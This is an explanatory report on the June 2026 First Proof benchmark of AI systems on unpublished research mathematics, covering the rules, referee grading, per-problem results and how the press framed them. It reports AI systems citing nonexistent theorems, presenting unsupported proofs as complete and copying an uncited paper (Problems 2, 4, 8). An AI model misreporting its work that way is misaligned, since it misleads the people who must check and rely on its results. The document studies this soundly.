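# How the press reported the June 2026 First Proof results as humans beating AI

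## What is First Proof, and how was the June 2026 test run?

First Proof is a project in which academic mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that the problems' authors have solved but not yet published. In June 2026 the project announced that the best of four systems had solved six of the ten problems, and that the four together had solved seven. Howlett (2026) covered the result in Scientific American under the headline *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, and Castelvecchi (2026) in Nature under *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. How well those headlines fit the score depends a good deal on how the test worked.

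### Why mathematicians set up their own test

Four mathematicians edit First Proof: Mohammed Abouzaid (Stanford), Nikhil Srivastava (University of California, Berkeley), Rachel Ward (University of Texas at Austin) and Lauren Williams (Harvard). Abouzaid and Ward came up with the project and invited the other two, according to Moskowitz's article *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, published by Harvard. Seven colleagues joined them for the first round, including Martin Hairer, who won a Fields Medal in 2014.

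In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) regard the contest questions that most AI mathematics benchmarks used as a poor stand-in for research. FrontierMath, a well-known set of harder problems, asks for answers that a computer can mark, such as a whole number, but research mathematicians mostly produce proofs, which the group held only a human expert could reliably judge. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and can see part of it. AI models are very good at searching the literature, so a model may answer correctly only because it found somebody else's solution. The group therefore wanted questions that had come up in a mathematician's own work and that the mathematician had since answered, but whose answers were nowhere on the internet.

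First Proof tests one stage of research, which is proving a statement that someone has already formulated. Before that stage, a mathematician usually has to decide what to ask and often has to invent the definitions that make the question precise. The organisers consider these earlier stages at least as important, and in June they still had no concrete proposal for testing them.

### The February trial

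On 5 February 2026 the eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas, small theorems used to prove larger ones. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less, which the group had encrypted and would release about a week later. Anyone could try the problems with any AI system, and there were no entry rules or official grading.

Google's Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematics, appeared to solve six of the ten problems, though experts disagreed about one of its proofs. An internal OpenAI model appeared to solve five. Publicly available models solved two in the organisers' own trials, and outsiders who linked several such models together solved only one more, as Howlett (2026) reported that March in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

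Nobody outside the companies could explain the gap with confidence. Google and OpenAI may have had better unreleased systems, but people may also have helped. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had worked with "expert feedback" from mathematicians, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Google reported no human intervention, which First Proof could not check. The answers were also hard to check because the errors were buried in long, confidently written arguments. Two of the problems were less new than the organisers had thought. An archived copy of Hairer's website contained a sketch of one proof, and somebody had already published something nearly identical to the other.

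### Choosing the ten problems

For the second batch, the organisers registered a nonprofit, the First Proof Foundation, and set out to build a formal benchmark. They announced it on 14 March and spent the next two months collecting problems. According to the official report, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), they asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight to solve, each with a complete proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public.

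Authors could discuss their problem with an AI system only under "zero data retention", meaning the provider keeps no record of the query. They could not work or consult for AI companies between March and September. Before the test, they also had to explain in writing what was new in their argument and how hard they thought the problem was.

According to these statements, the problems took very different amounts of time to solve. Sucharit Sarkar and two co-authors needed a few hours to settle a question in topology, while Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on one about lattices. Most of the problems take a page of definitions to state, but the third, from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zurich, is short. Given some non-negative weights that add up to 1, and a coin toss for each that lands heads with probability *p*, for which values of *p* is the total weight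 on the heads at least *p* with probability at least *p*? Calling this problem "already solved" needs a qualification, because Milojević and Sudakov's main result covers only values of *p* up to 10<sup>-46</sup>, and they suspect that a proof for everything up to 1/3 would be very hard.

In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert, a mathematician who wrote one of the candidate problems, says that about twenty went into a preliminary trial. Between 23 and 30 April, the problem authors gave their problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. They wanted to know whether a model could understand the question, and whether a standard method or a closely related published proof would solve it. The organisers dropped two problems at this stage, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and the other because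 a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

The models solved none of the ten problems that made the final set. This screening matters for any comparison between the AI systems and people, but it was weaker than the test that followed because the authors could not try GPT-5.5 Pro, the model three of the four entrants would rely on. That model was not available with zero data retention. Gilbert recalls that the trial versions also did not search the web.

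A human expert then checked each author's solution, and the organisers picked ten problems that balanced fields, places and apparent difficulty. They held back a few others, including Gilbert's, for an informal public experiment later in June. The April models had struggled with one step of Gilbert's problem, but Gilbert expected AI to solve that step soon because OpenAI was announcing results in combinatorics so quickly that spring.

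### Which systems could enter

A system could enter only if it ran on models that any member of the public could use on 28 May 2026. Entrants could submit a model by itself or with a harness, which is software that calls one or more models many times, has their answers checked and assembles a final solution. Entrants also had to let First Proof publish their code, logs and output, and their systems had to perform about as well as the best public models did with a single prompt.

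Williams told Howlett that a test meant as a public service had to use models the public can get. Abouzaid and colleagues add the proviso "given sufficient funding" in their June report. The policy seems to have become stricter over the spring. In March, Abouzaid told Howlett that First Proof would need to run any non-public model itself, which did not rule out such models. Moskowitz reports that the organisers eventually turned down offers to test the most advanced internal models.

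The rule excluded Aletheia, the top scorer in February, and the full version of Claude Mythos, as Castelvecchi pointed out in Nature. Anthropic had announced Mythos, its strongest model, on 7 April but gave access only to a small group of partners because it could find security holes in software (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Fable 5, the first model of that class available to the general public, came out on 9 June, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). That was twelve days after the cut-off and one day before First Proof published its results.

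So the second batch measured what an outsider with a few thousand dollars could get from AI at the end of May, not how good the best AI was on that date. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs informal AI benchmarks, told Castelvecchi that for this reason he would have liked the laboratories' internal models to be tested.

### The four systems

OpenAI was the only large company to take part. The other three entrants were university teams with harnesses. The running times and costs below come from the June report by Abouzaid and colleagues.

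| System | Team | Base model | Running time | Model costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | GPT-5.5 Pro, with some use of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.9 hours | $3,186 |
| B: UCLA Moonshot Harness | University of California, Los Angeles | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23.1 hours | $4,799 |
| C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, with one prompt per problem | 5.8 hours | $117 |
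| D: Momus | Princeton University | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8 hours | $1,014 |

(The cost for ProofCouncil and the time for ChatGPT each leave out problem 6, and the cost for Momus is an estimate from its token counts.)

Three of the four systems used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro as their main model, so comparing A, B and C mostly shows what a harness adds to it. Google's and Anthropic's models had a much smaller role, and no entrant used Claude as its main model.

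ProofCouncil, which scored highest, also appears in press reports as IMProofBench or the ETH system. The paper *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger et al., 2026) explains how the system works. One copy of GPT-5.5 Pro, the author, writes a proof, keeps notes on failed attempts and revises the text each round. A second copy, the critic, looks for gaps. If the author gets stuck, it can ask a "council" of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another copy of GPT-5.5 Pro, which answer without seeing one another's replies. The author can also hand a calculation to an agent with specialised algebra software.

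The critic's memory of earlier drafts helps it follow progress but can also make it more likely to accept a bad argument, so the software replaces it with a fresh critic every three rounds. The software accepts a proof as finished only when a critic with no memory of the earlier drafts approves it. Otherwise, the loop continues until it reaches its limit on rounds, time or money.

The computer scientist Amit Sahai led the UCLA team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao. The team had won a $250,000 grant in April from the Laude Institute for work on AI as a research partner, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant* (2026). Sanjeev Arora and Liam Fowl built Momus at Princeton. OpenAI's entry had no external harness. Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI supplied one short prompt asking for a complete and rigorous proof, and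 First Proof used it for every problem with the model's reasoning effort at the highest setting.

### The run

To address February's doubts about human help, First Proof ran the test itself between 28 May and 1 June, on cloud machines that it rented from Amazon and controlled. Each system started on a fresh machine, received all ten problems in one file and had up to 24 hours to return ten written solutions of at most twelve pages each. The systems could use the internet to call their models and fetch papers. Nobody could give them hints or ask for a second try, but there was no limit on the number of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) they could use.

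Technical faults affected two of the runs. Repeated errors from OpenAI's servers left ProofCouncil with no answer to problem 6, so the referees had 39 solutions to grade instead of 40. The Princeton team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of Momus's calls, so Momus's results probably understate what the harness can do.

### How the referees graded the answers

Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications on 4 and 5 June to referee the solutions. The problems' authors had suggested them as experts in the relevant fields. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees. The referees had two days, whereas Howlett notes that refereeing a proof for a journal typically takes half a year or more.

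They used four grades, modelled on journal practice:

- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: there are a few errors, which the writer could readily correct.
- *Major revisions*: the strategy may work, but carrying it out would take significant further work.
- *Reject*: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

First Proof counts the first two as passing grades, so the line between minor and major revisions determines whether a system has solved a problem. When some referees asked where that line was, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician who knows the field repairing the gap. The gap was minor if the referee would trust that person to get it right without seeing the correction, and major if the referee would want to check the repair.

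The editors added that a comprehensible and correct proof could never be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. A pass therefore certifies that the mathematics is correct, but a journal might still have rejected the paper. Even a solution that borrowed heavily from an uncited source could pass.

The referees did not know which system had written which solution, but the editors did. This leaves some room for bias, because the editors turned the referees' recommendations into a single verdict for each solution. But First Proof published the solutions, the referee reports and the reasons for each decision on 10 June, so other mathematicians can check the verdicts.

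### Who paid

The February trial had no funding. The second batch had support from the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund, and unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. A contribution from Google's charitable arm was pending in June. The foundation had asked for donations from the companies whose systems it was considering testing. It spent the money on creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including modest research funding for each referee, and gave none of it to the editors or directors.

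OpenAI both donated money and entered the test, while Anthropic donated but did not enter. OpenAI's dual role is less worrying because it did not run its own model and the referees did not know whose work they were reading.

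## What did the AI systems get right and wrong?

The four systems returned 39 solutions, and 17 of them passed. ProofCouncil had passing solutions to six problems, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to five each, and Princeton's Momus to one. The table shows the editors' decision on each solution, as Abouzaid and colleagues published it in June.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
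|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Random differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
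| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids and tropical geometry | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passes** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |

("Flawless" is short for "essentially flawless", and "minor" and "major" for the two kinds of revisions. Flawless and minor are passes.)

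At least one system earned a pass on seven of the ten problems, and none earned a pass on Problems 4, 8 or 10. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, gives the same total.

### Why some reports say "six or seven"

ProofCouncil lost its answer to Problem 6 because of the errors from OpenAI's servers. Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that the answer would otherwise have been rated "essentially flawless". ProofCouncil has the same main model as ChatGPT and did at least as well as ChatGPT on each of the other nine problems. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 6 was essentially flawless, and so was the answer from UCLA's harness, which also runs on that model.

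According to a note on running times in the June report, ChatGPT's answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry. ProofCouncil's entry for that problem was left blank. Schmitt and colleagues, who built ProofCouncil, treat the systems alike by excluding Problem 6, which gives ProofCouncil six out of nine and ChatGPT four. Another way is to count Problem 6 as solved by ProofCouncil, which makes the score seven to five. Either way, ProofCouncil leads by two problems, compared with one in the official score of six to five.

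Howlett also gives "six or seven" for the best system, but attributes the range to answers near the line between minor and major revisions. The published decisions do not support this explanation, because none of ProofCouncil's three failing answers was close to passing. The referees disagreed about its answer to Problem 8, but only over whether to reject it or ask for major revisions.

A later paper supports this reading. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) turned the June referee reports into a test for proof-checking software. They dropped one system whose proofs had especially many errors, presumably Momus, and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. ProofCouncil, UCLA and ChatGPT had exactly 13 failing solutions between them, so it seems no referee wanted to pass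 any of those.

Howlett gives ChatGPT "four to five" problems, while the official count is five. The four may again come from leaving out Problem 6. It may instead come from leaving out Problem 2, where the referees noticed that ChatGPT had attributed a result to the wrong person but decided not to lower the grade.

In Nature, Castelvecchi ranked UCLA second and OpenAI third. But both systems passed the same five problems, and ChatGPT gave two essentially flawless answers while UCLA's system gave one. The June report lists UCLA as System B and ChatGPT as System C, but the letters only follow the order in which the teams confirmed they would take part.

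By October the organisers seem to have credited ProofCouncil with a seventh problem from the June round. In the press release for the next round, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems and OpenAI's model seven, each two more than in June, which implies June scores of seven and five.

Another panel of mathematicians reached different totals. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RMA*, chose experts to grade the four systems and report seven passes for ProofCouncil, three each for UCLA and ChatGPT, and one for Momus. These figures need some caution because the team was comparing the entrants with its own system, which scored highest, with eight passes, and because seven passes for ProofCouncil are hard to reconcile with its missing answer. Still, the lower totals for UCLA and ChatGPT suggest that a stricter panel might have failed some of the answers that First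 Proof passed with minor revisions.

Momus's score of one pass is the least reliable of the four. The Princeton team found signs of a timeout or a race condition (a bug in which the result depends on which process finishes first) in at least four of its calls. One sign was that Momus's controlling software had inserted "Disclaimer" statements into the output. Momus might have scored higher without these faults, but they do not obviously explain all nine failures. On Problems 1 and 8, for example, it tried to prove false statements.

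### Problem 5: a correct and new proof

ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5 impressed the referees most. The problem is about something like a string fixed at both ends. The string tends to straighten out, while random noise jolts every point at every moment. An upward push, loosely speaking infinitely strong, acts only where the string's height is exactly zero. In the long run the string can reach a statistical equilibrium, in which it keeps moving but the probabilities of its shapes no longer change. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti asked whether it can have more than one equilibrium.

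It cannot, but the usual proofs work only if the push changes less abruptly with height. The three authors instead compared how the string behaves from different starting shapes as time goes to infinity.

ProofCouncil's proof deals with finite times instead. It splits time into short pieces and uses the stochastic sewing lemma to bound the total effect of the push. The bound shows that the push only slightly disturbs a simpler string with noise but no push, whose equilibrium is a standard Gaussian distribution. So any set of shapes with probability zero in that equilibrium also has probability zero for the real string at any later time. A classical argument then shows that the real string has at most one equilibrium.

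The human authors also needed the sewing lemma, but Abouzaid and colleagues note that ProofCouncil used it differently and reached a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless. They criticized only the presentation, because some notation was undefined and the text did not explain early enough why its first lemma mattered.

The other systems failed on this problem, although UCLA and ChatGPT used the same main model as ProofCouncil. UCLA's answer listed several conditions, any one of which would settle the question, but stated that none had been shown to hold. Momus also returned an openly partial solution. ChatGPT presented its answer as complete but misquoted a theorem at the decisive step. The proof needed a property to hold for every starting shape, and the theorem guarantees it only for almost every shape. A reader from another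 field could easily have missed the difference.

### Problem 2: a correct proof without proper credit

A Möbius band is a strip of paper given a half twist and joined at its ends. Making one gets harder as the strip gets shorter relative to its width. In 1977 Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that the length must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times the width, and in 2025 Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof. Mathematicians already knew how to make bands arbitrarily close to this limit.

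For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a strip made of flat triangles. Each triangle must become shorter along the edge of the strip and longer along its other two sides. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit. Schwartz's theorem does not cover these triangles, so a solver had to find a new proof or see that the 2025 paper was relevant and adapt its argument. Schwartz wrote before the test that a correct solution unlike the published one would be wildly impressive.

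ProofCouncil, UCLA and ChatGPT all adapted the argument correctly, but none found a different one. The most original part was ProofCouncil's way of building bands close to the limit, which surprised the referees because it used only six triangles.

The three systems gave Schwartz little or no credit. ProofCouncil's answer followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, including special terms such as "T-patterns" and the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues think a journal would probably have rejected a human author at once for this. UCLA's answer used the same labels and cited two much older works on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz's. One referee, recognisable from the comment as Schwartz, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited. ChatGPT cited the paper, but only as background to the second half of its proof, although the first half was the part that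 followed Schwartz closely.

Momus, by contrast, cited Schwartz's theorem but failed because it applied the theorem directly to the triangles, which the problem's wording was meant to prevent.

The three passes are evidence that the systems can find the right paper and adapt a difficult proof to a new setting, which would be useful to many mathematicians. They are weaker evidence about originality than Problem 5 is. They also depend on First Proof's rule that a correct proof could not fail for bad citations alone.

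### Problem 3: a partial answer that missed the key connection

ProofCouncil's pass on Problem 3 is the most debatable of its six passes. Each coin toss in the problem has a weight, and the task is to find the values of *p*, the chance of heads, for which the weights on the heads total at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights are.

Simple examples show that this fails for some values of *p*. With three equal weights and *p* = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads, which has probability 0.352. Three equal weights also rule out every other *p* between 1/3 and 1/2, and two equal weights rule out every *p* between 1/2 and 1.

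If *p* is 1/*k* for some whole number *k*, the inequality always holds. Suppose each weight is thrown at random into one of *k* bins. The bins hold a total weight of 1, so at least one of them must hold 1/*k* or more. Since the bins are all alike, any given bin has at least a one in *k* chance of holding that much. The contents of a given bin are like the weights on the heads, because each weight lands there with probability 1/*k*.

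ProofCouncil established these facts and added the values 2/*k* for *k* of at least 6. The referees thought this family was new. It adds 2/7, 2/9, 2/11 and so on, since 2/*k* reduces to one of the earlier values when *k* is even. The proof works by counting how many pairs of bins hold at least their fair share of the weight.

The same question for larger groups of bins leads to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove for almost forty years. Suppose that *n* numbers add up to at least zero, and that *n* is at least 4*m*. The conjecture is that at least a fraction *m*/*n* of all groups of *m* of these numbers also add up to at least zero. Milojević and Sudakov regard spotting this connection as the main novelty of their solution. It let them settle every *p* up to 10<sup>-46</sup> by using a theorem by Alexey Pokrovskiy, who proved the conjecture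 when *n* is enormously larger than *m*.

ProofCouncil's central tool was a thinly disguised special case of the conjecture, but the system did not recognise this and so did not find Pokrovskiy's theorem. All three referees still recommended minor revisions, because what it had proved was correct and partly new. ProofCouncil did not fully answer the question, but requiring a complete answer would have been unfair because Milojević and Sudakov had not settled every value of *p* either.

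UCLA and ChatGPT attempted a much stronger result, the inequality for every *p* up to 1/3, and failed. Both used two lemmas that they attributed to published papers, but the papers do not contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas, and a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's would imply a form of another open conjecture. Momus proved the case 1/*k* but wrongly conjectured that no other values worked except zero.

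### Problem 4: a theorem that does not exist

Larry Guth of MIT took Problem 4 from an unpublished paper. The problem concerns two four-dimensional boxes and a map that carries the first onto the second without enlarging the area of any surface. Such a map can stretch a box in one direction if it squeezes it in others. Guth asked for a proof that if the first box's shortest side is much shorter than the second's, then either the product of the first box's two longest sides or its volume must exceed a certain bound that depends on the second box.

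The prompt had asked for either a complete proof or a careful citation for each intermediate statement. ChatGPT's answer relied on a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed this theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such result. The rest of the proof was valid, but one referee wrote that it "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

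Two inequalities on the first page of Momus's answer were false. Doubling every edge of both boxes multiplies the left side of each inequality by 16 and the right side by 32, so neither can hold for boxes of every size. UCLA's harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.

ProofCouncil came closest, with an answer that went beyond the existing literature and contained some of Guth's ideas, though not the most novel one. It then reduced the problem to a complicated inequality, but gave no reason to think the inequality was true or easier to prove. The answer was clearly labelled as incomplete, which makes it much more useful than ChatGPT's failed answer, because a mathematician could build on the partial result without first having to discover that the main claim had no support.

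### The other six problems

Problem 7 was the only problem that all four systems passed. It asks whether a certain space can always be shrunk continuously to a point. The answer is no, and each system found a counterexample. ProofCouncil also identified the space in its example as an ordinary sphere, a stronger result than the others proved.

On Problem 6, ChatGPT followed the same general strategy as the human authors. One referee described its proof as the human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". On Problem 1, the answers from UCLA and ChatGPT were correct and very similar, but they did not mention closely related work by the mathematician Turetsky.

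Problem 9 was more open-ended, because it asks for a description of what certain numbers count, and many descriptions are possible. ProofCouncil, UCLA and ChatGPT each found a different correct description, and none matched the authors'. The referees liked ProofCouncil's best of the three, though they found it more contrived than the human one.

On two of the three unsolved problems, AI systems had a plausible plan but did not complete the proof. On Problem 8, ProofCouncil's proof depended on a fact that it claimed was in the literature. Of the two works it cited, one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees suspect that the fact is true, but after spending a lot of time on it, they concluded that proving it would take substantial work. On Problem 10, ProofCouncil had the right approach, but one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a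 week to repair the write-up. ChatGPT also had a workable strategy but did not prove its main technical lemmas.

Johannes Schmitt, who led the ProofCouncil team, described two kinds of failure to Castelvecchi. In some cases the systems lacked one unexpected idea that the human solution used, and in others they had the right structure but could not carry out the details. Problem 4 looks like the first kind, and Problems 8 and 10 look more like the second. Lauren Williams, one of the editors, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature than the rest, but were not clearly harder.

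### Long on the easy steps, short on the hard ones

Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI solutions often worked out routine steps in minute detail but passed quickly over the most difficult one, attributing it to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain it. The referees complained of this repeatedly. Nikhil Srivastava, another editor, told Moskowitz that they had noticed an unusual "texture", with many citations for the easy steps and less detail for the hard ones.

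ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8 was readable but spent a long time on easy material. At the crucial step it offered one vague paragraph, citing well-known works that had nothing to do with the claim. Even correct answers could dwell tediously on easy material. UCLA's solution to Problem 9 explained that (*d* − 1) − *b* equals *d* − *b* − 1, and its solution to Problem 1 proved things that no mathematician would bother to prove.

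When a human expert treats the small points in a paper carefully, it is usually some sign that they have been careful with the large ones. This was not true of the AI systems' work, so the referees had to find the hard part of each problem and check whether the AI had addressed it at all.

The quality of the systems' writing varied. The referees thought ChatGPT's explanation on Problem 1 was perhaps slightly better than the average human one, and one referee considered ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 7 close to what a mathematician might have written. But none of the solutions to Problems 2 and 7 included a diagram, which readers in those fields would expect.

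The referees found citation problems in the work of all four systems, even though the harnesses included steps to check references. Some answers left out papers that the systems had evidently used, and others cited papers for results that those papers did not contain. Leaving out a citation is unfair to another mathematician, but an editor can add it in minutes, whereas a false citation can hide the lack of a proof, as on Problem 4.

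### Could software have caught the errors?

Mohammed Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". ProofCouncil had a built-in critic to check its proofs. According to Schmitt and colleagues, it helped stop incorrect proofs on almost every problem. But on Problem 10, a critic that had seen earlier drafts accepted the unfinished proof seven times, and each time a fresh critic rejected it.

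But on Problem 8 even a fresh critic accepted the flawed proof, and on Problem 3 the critic rejected every draft of the answer that the referees later passed. Afterwards, the ProofCouncil team gave the Problem 8 answer to GPT-5.5 Pro again. The model identified part of the weak spot but called for only minor revisions, which would have been a pass. It changed its verdict to major revisions when the team showed it the human solution, and fully accepted the objection only after seeing the referees' reports, neither of which a mathematician would have for a new problem.

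Barkallah and colleagues tried to improve on this by having a model break each proof into small, self-contained pieces and check them one at a time. In a single pass with this method, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors the June referees had identified, compared with 54% when it read each proof whole. About a quarter of the errors it reported did not match anything the referees had found. The sample is small (24 errors in 16 proofs), but the results suggest that software could not have replaced the thirty referees in June.

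### What the answers cost

Model costs ranged from $117 for ChatGPT to $4,799 for UCLA's harness. Renting the cloud machines added a total of less than $35 for all four runs.

ProofCouncil keeps revising until its critic accepts the answer or it reaches a limit, so the problems it failed to solve tended to be expensive. It spent between $36 and $86 on each of the four problems that it and ChatGPT both passed. Problems 3 and 5, which ProofCouncil passed and ChatGPT did not, cost $712 and $313. ProofCouncil's three failing answers together cost $1,945, more than half of the $3,186 it spent.

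ProofCouncil spent $951 on Problem 4, the most any system spent on a single problem. This is probably one of the cases Abouzaid meant when telling Howlett that systems had spent almost $1,000 to get a wrong answer, although ProofCouncil had described its answer as incomplete.

UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT, and its answers passed on the same five problems. On this test, it added nothing to what the model could do with a single prompt, while the other harness added two problems. But each system ran only once, so some of the difference may be luck. For the price of ProofCouncil's run, First Proof could have put all ten problems to ChatGPT 27 times. It did not try this, and a mathematician who did would still have to work out which answers were correct.

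## What did the first news reports say?

Four journalists did their own reporting on the second batch. Howlett's article for Scientific American came out on 10 June, the day First Proof published the results, and Castelvecchi's for Nature's news section followed two days later. The Washington Post published Johnson's (2026) *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* on 14 June. Moskowitz, a Harvard staff writer, wrote an undated article for the university, which employs Lauren Williams and had hosted the referees.

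| Report | Headline | From the subheading | Score in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howlett, Scientific American | AI scores a "C–" on its hardest math test yet | "The best model got six or seven of the 10 questions basically right" | Six or seven, both for the best system and for all four together |
| Castelvecchi, Nature | Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test | AI systems "still fall short of top human expertise" | Six for the best system |
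| Johnson, Washington Post | For centuries, math has been a human endeavor. Does AI mean it's over? | "Some worry the academic discipline now faces an existential threat" | Seven for all four systems together |
| Moskowitz, Harvard | First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI | Humans are "still doing the heavy lifting" | No total, but a chart of the grades |

The scores are nearly all compatible, except that Howlett gives "six to seven" for the four systems together and the official report gives seven. A mathematician with access to the best system would have got six of the ten problems, while the four systems got seven between them. Castelvecchi used six in the article with the most discouraging headline for AI, and Johnson used seven in the article that expresses the most worry about mathematicians. But a difference of one problem is too small to explain how much the headlines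 differ.

### An unexplained letter grade

The C– in Scientific American's headline did not come from First Proof, whose editors put each solution into one of four categories and gave no system an overall grade. The C– appears nowhere else in the article, and Howlett doesn't explain who chose it or how six or seven out of ten became a C–. Magazine editors often write the headlines, so it may not have been Howlett's idea.

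The text gives a different verdict, that language models are emerging as "useful—albeit deeply flawed—assistants" for mathematical research. That is hard to guess from a C–, which most American readers will associate with barely coping with a course. An assistant who proves six unpublished results in a day and gets the rest wrong could be well worth having if someone can tell which six proofs are correct.

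Howlett doubted that this would be easy. The models also produced "copious amounts of garbage", and people needed "heroic interventions to sift sense from slop". Williams called grading AI solutions painful and thankless. The article also reported that the systems were good at finding obscure references and at trying familiar techniques in new places. Abouzaid described one case in which the AI worked through a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

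Abouzaid, one of the organisers, also fears that grant proposals will one day need large budgets for buying tokens from technology companies. Williams, another organiser, hopes that mathematicians can press those companies to make their products cite properly. Someone who read only the headline would learn about neither AI's usefulness nor these concerns, though the subheading does give the score.

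Howlett quoted only Williams and Abouzaid, both editors of First Proof, so the first major report had no comment from an entrant or an independent mathematician. The article came out on the day of the results, which left others little time to read 39 proofs and the referees' reports.

### A comparison with people who did not take the test

Nature's headline was the only one of the four to say that people had done better. Castelvecchi also wrote in the opening paragraph that the AI models "didn't live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians". A reader could easily imagine that mathematicians and AI models had competed on the same ten problems.

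No mathematician took the test. The article compares AI with the people who wrote the problems, and Castelvecchi explains further down that they had already solved them in their own research. The article gives no human score or solving times. It also describes the problem writers as ten researchers who provided one question each, but Abouzaid and colleagues list seventeen contributors and credit six of the problems to two or three people each.

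Apart from this comparison, the article is careful and in some ways the most informative of the four. Castelvecchi explained how the test differed from earlier ones and quoted a wider range of people than Howlett did. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University praised the tighter controls, Johannes Schmitt spoke for the winning team, Williams spoke for the organisers, and Kevin Barreto commented as an outsider. Avigad had some connection to First Proof, because the institute Avigad heads had agreed to host the online forum for its next public experiment.

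Schmitt also told Castelvecchi that the team had asked mathematicians for problems to tune ProofCouncil on and had received thirty within days. This fits oddly with a story about humans outperforming AI, since mathematicians had helped build the best system and had apparently been keen to do so.

The "AI" in the headline was four systems built on publicly available models. Castelvecchi said this, and named Google's Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos as systems the rules had excluded. But this comes well after the comparison with top mathematicians, so a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would not know that some of the strongest systems were absent.

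### Seven passes as a threat to mathematics

Johnson's article in the Washington Post covers the same event in nearly the opposite mood. It opens with thirty mathematicians at Harvard grading AI's answers to a difficult problem set, and reports that the answers to seven of the ten problems received a passing grade. Johnson called the preceding weeks "a head-spinning month for math".

In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Mathematicians then published the Leiden Declaration, a manifesto on the ethical and transparent use of AI that had more than 2,300 signatories. Johnson described the Erdős result at some length before returning to First Proof. Much of the alarm in the article therefore comes from the earlier result, and the same ten problems might have come across quite differently without it.

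The people Johnson interviewed did not think that mathematics was over. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University who helped write the declaration, expected mathematicians' work to change but not disappear. Even Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, said the Erdős result was not the end of human mathematics. Bubeck was also First Proof's contact for OpenAI's entry, and Johnson disclosed that the Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. Someone who read only the headline and subheading would learn none of this, nor that there had been a test.

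Johnson and Howlett also described the failures very differently. Johnson reported that a few solutions were flawless, others needed minor revisions and "some were just failures", although more than half of the 39 solutions had failed. Howlett's "copious amounts of garbage" is closer to what the referees had to read. It is still consistent with Johnson's seven out of ten, which counts a problem as solved if one system got it right, however many bad answers the others gave. Johnson's figure is closer to what a mathematician could have taken away from the exercise.

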